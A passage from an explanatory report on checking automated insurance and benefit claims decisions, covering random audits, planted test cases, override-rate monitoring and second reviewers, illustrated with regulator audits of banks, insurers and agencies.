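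The tests worked, but managers who wanted to keep the caps could cancel the tests. The chief compliance officer also removed mention of the caps from a presentation for the chief executive, and bank officials hid them from the OCC, the bank's main regulator. The OCC had recommended an independent check of the monitoring system. Instead, the system's manager wrote the review, and a colleague signed a statement that it made sense after the manager assured him that he wasn't "validating anything". Someone who doesn't run the queue should therefore control such tests and be able to report the results to the board.

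A claims payer can still have good reason to set its threshold according to staff capacity for a while, as with the 0.90 setting in the worked example. U.S. Bank, however, did so for at least five years and stopped measuring what it was missing.

### Random audits of settled claims

Tests near a threshold don't reveal errors among high-scoring claims. To estimate the error rate across all the claims the software settles, a payer has to take a random sample of them and have a careful reviewer decide each one again.

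A random sample of 300 automatically settled claims will contain about three errors if 1% of such claims are wrong, and about nine if 3% are. These are the error rates in the worked example at thresholds of 0.95 and 0.85, respectively. At $15 a review, the sample costs $4,500. Even a daily audit would cost far less than choosing the lower threshold over careful review of the longer queue, which cost $66,000 a day in that example.

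The software may have made errors even if a sample contains none. If 1% of claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A sample of 300 with no errors therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 claims with no errors and costs $45,000.

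When the counts are this small, chance can change an audit's result. Suppose the payer investigates whenever a sample of 300 contains six or more errors. It will raise a false alarm about 8% of the time when the true error rate is 1%, and miss a rate of 3% about 11% of the time. If it repeats the audit, the chance of missing the 3% rate both times is about 1%.

The payer can find a problem sooner by sampling the claims that the software settles only because of the change. When the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the software settles 2,000 more claims a day, and 10% of them are wrong. A sample of 100 of these claims will contain about ten errors, slightly more than a sample of 300 drawn from everything the software settles. The payer still needs the broader sample to detect new faults among the other 7,000 claims.

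The same method works after a bulk clearance if the agency kept a list of the cases and its reason for clearing each one. SBA inspectors needed only 176 loan files to find that staff had cleared flags using memos that didn't cover those flags.

Random samples often miss rare, expensive mistakes. If one settled claim in 10,000 contains a $500,000 error, the average loss is $50 a claim, but a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such an error. A payer can instead review every claim above a certain amount and sample the rest.

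### Why the queue and appeals aren't enough

The South Carolina insurer relied on a random review of 15% of the claims that had needed manual work, so its staff couldn't find errors in claims that the software had settled alone. In the worked example, with the threshold at 0.85, such a review would leave out 270 of the software's 570 daily errors.

A sample of appeals leaves out every approval and every unchallenged denial, so it wouldn't have revealed the payments EDD made after removing its identity alerts.

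The South Carolina auditors examined 38 claim lines with codes that should have changed the price, for instance because a patient had several procedures. Processors had priced 11 of them (29%) wrongly, at a net cost of $11,575. The auditors had deliberately picked expensive claims, so 29% isn't an estimate for all claims of this kind, but it was a good reason to look at them separately. The insurer agreed to review 15% of these manually handled claims each month, which leaves 85% of them unchecked. The auditors considered the insurer's controls generally effective apart from these problems and the missing approvals.

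### Test cases with known answers

A payer can test whether reviewers read the files by putting claims with known answers into the queue. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, explains that airport security systems do something similar by inserting fake images of dangerous objects among real baggage scans. People often overlook things they rarely encounter, and the fake images make threats less rare. Planted errors might also keep claims reviewers alert, although reviewing a claim takes minutes rather than the seconds spent on a baggage scan.

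A few test cases with planted errors are enough to expose a reviewer who isn't reading. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would miss five planted errors in a row, but a reviewer who catches 80% of errors has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of missing all five.

Measuring a reviewer's skill takes more cases. Suppose the payer plants 20 errors and passes each reviewer who catches at least 14. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run will fail about 9% of the time, and one who catches only 60% will pass about 25% of the time, so the payer shouldn't discipline anyone over one such test.

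Some of the test cases should contain correct recommendations, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting every recommendation. The planted errors should include both wrongful payments and wrongful denials. If a department plants only fraudulent claims, it will test only how well its staff catch fraud, and it may teach them to suspect every claimant.

Reading 20 test cases at $15 each costs about $300 per reviewer, but writing believable ones takes more work. The payer also has to make sure that no test case produces a real payment or denial letter. Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests, and the payer learns little about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Claims that score above the threshold never enter the queue, so the payer has to test those differently. For example, it could submit a duplicate bill at the start of the process and see whether the software stops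 it.

### What override rates can and can't show

A payer can usually monitor overrides with little effort from its system's logs, but the numbers are hard to interpret. In the 2011 guidance, bank regulators said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, were often a sign that the model needed revision. They expected banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the decisions turned out.

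The FDIC's 2007 manual for examining credit card lenders puts more emphasis on the danger of departing from a good score, warning that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score" (FDIC, 2024). But it accepts that the override rate may rise temporarily for business reasons, for example while a bank gains confidence in a new system. FDIC examiners check whether managers review override reports and track how the resulting accounts perform.

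On April 17, 2026, US bank regulators replaced the 2011 text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which has no passage on overrides. The new text still advises banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and have independent experts challenge the model. It doesn't cover fixed-rule systems, generative AI or agentic AI, and banks won't face supervisory criticism just for failing to follow it.

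OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the regulator's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. All this guidance was for banks, so insurers never had to follow it. The old advice on overrides is still sensible for claims, but a payer can no longer present it as the current banking standard.

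The worked example shows why an override rate means little unless we also know whether the overrides were correct. At the 0.95 threshold, careful reviewers change 400 of the 3,000 decisions in the queue, or 13%, and every change corrects an error. If other reviewers changed 400 decisions at random, they would have the same override rate, but they would correct about 67 errors and wrongly change 333 correct decisions.

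A very low override rate could mean that the software is accurate, that nobody is reading the files, or that staff fear the consequences of disagreeing. A very high rate could mean that the software is bad or that reviewers are ignoring good advice. To tell these explanations apart, the payer can have someone else decide a random sample of claims again, including some where the first reviewer agreed with the software.

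Setting a target for the override rate can prevent reviewers from correcting errors or force them to add new ones. In the queue of 3,000, the software makes 500 errors. If managers allow reviewers to change no more than 5% of decisions, they can correct only 150, so at least 350 errors remain. If managers demand changes to at least 20%, even a reviewer who catches every error has to change 100 correct decisions. Staff can also meet either target by choosing easy cases or avoiding difficult ones.

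Changing the threshold can change the override rate even if the reviewers work as before. When the threshold falls to 0.85, careful reviewers change 240 of the 1,000 remaining decisions, so their override rate rises from 13% to 24%. A manager who sees only that increase may conclude that the software has become worse or the staff more stubborn. Override reports should therefore show the threshold in force and how many claims went to review.

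The logs are more useful for finding a missing step. The inspector general's audit of Horizon Blue Cross and Blue Shield of New Jersey, also titled *Audit of the Claims Processing and Payment Operations* (2025), found four claim lines that the software had correctly deferred for medical review. Processors overrode the deferrals and paid the claim lines without a review, at a cost of $20,064. Horizon could have found these payments by searching for overridden deferrals with no medical review on file.

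The same audit found a much larger problem that came mainly from the system. Starting in April 2022, a fault in its pricing process caused Horizon to overpay some claims from out-of-network providers, although processors also bypassed the system in some cases. The auditors estimated the overpayments at $10.6 million across 4,805 claims, about 530 times the cost of the four overrides. Monitoring overrides would not have caught the claims that the system overpaid without staff involvement.

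Horizon said it discovered the fault in August 2022, but it didn't fix the problem until about January 2024 and had barely begun recovering the money when the audit started. The $10.6 million is extrapolated from nine claims, and all the potential overcharges in the audit came to less than 0.5% of what Horizon had paid.

Review times have similar limits, except in extreme cases such as Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can leave a file open while they do something else. Managers would do better to use unusually short times to choose which decisions to check.

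### When a second reviewer helps

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% of errors will get past both. In the worked example, adding the second reviewer would reduce the errors left in the queue from 100 to 20. A second review of all 3,000 claims would cost $45,000 a day and prevent $48,000 of losses, so it would barely pay for itself. Whether a second review is worth the money depends on which claims get it.

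| Confidence score | Cost of second reviews | Errors they catch | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.95 | $30,000 | 32 | $19,200 |
| Below 0.85 | $15,000 | 48 | $28,800 |

Second review is worthwhile for the lowest-scoring claims but not for the middle group. These figures also assume that the second reviewer works as hard as the first and makes different mistakes.

Cymek tested how hard second reviewers work by asking people to search images for a rare letter. In one experiment, second inspectors saw marks they thought a colleague had made. They spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. The difference between second inspectors and people working alone was not statistically reliable.

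The pairs still found more targets than people working alone, about six of nine compared with about three in the last part of the experiment, when the marks stopped appearing. They also raised more false alarms over the whole experiment, an average of 4.3 compared with 1.6. In claims work, a false alarm might be a reviewer refusing a valid claim.

The evidence is mixed on whether hiding the first decision improves the second check. In Cymek's other experiment, second inspectors did not see the first inspector's marks, and the pairs did about as well as those in the first experiment. In an earlier study where people did several tasks at once, second inspectors checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's results. Claims reviewers also do several tasks at once, so a payer has some reason to hide the first decision, at least on important cases.

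A second reviewer who follows the same bad instructions will repeat the mistake. Horizon's staff wrongly handled 163 urgent-care claims because they relied on a website written for members when deciding which claims the surprise-billing law covered, and the website didn't mention urgent-care centres. A colleague who checked the same page would have agreed with every decision, but an auditor who used the official manual could see the error.

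A second review may change few decisions. In the 2024 fiscal year, the Social Security Administration had reviewers check 3,675 decisions to continue people's disability benefits. They returned 71 (1.9%), and the agency expected about 25 to change, or about one for every 147 reviews. The reviews may still be worth the cost, because a disability benefit can last for years.

Better case selection can make reviews more productive. GAO's *Social Security* (1990) estimated that the agency's reviews saved $69 million in 1988 but corrected only about 10.5% of wrongful approvals. Focusing on the most error-prone cases could have saved another $32 million but would have required more medical staff.

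Both sets of figures cover only decisions in the claimant's favour. Reviews of that kind can't find people whom an agency wrongly refused. If examiners know that only their approvals will get a second look, their safest choice is to deny a doubtful claim.
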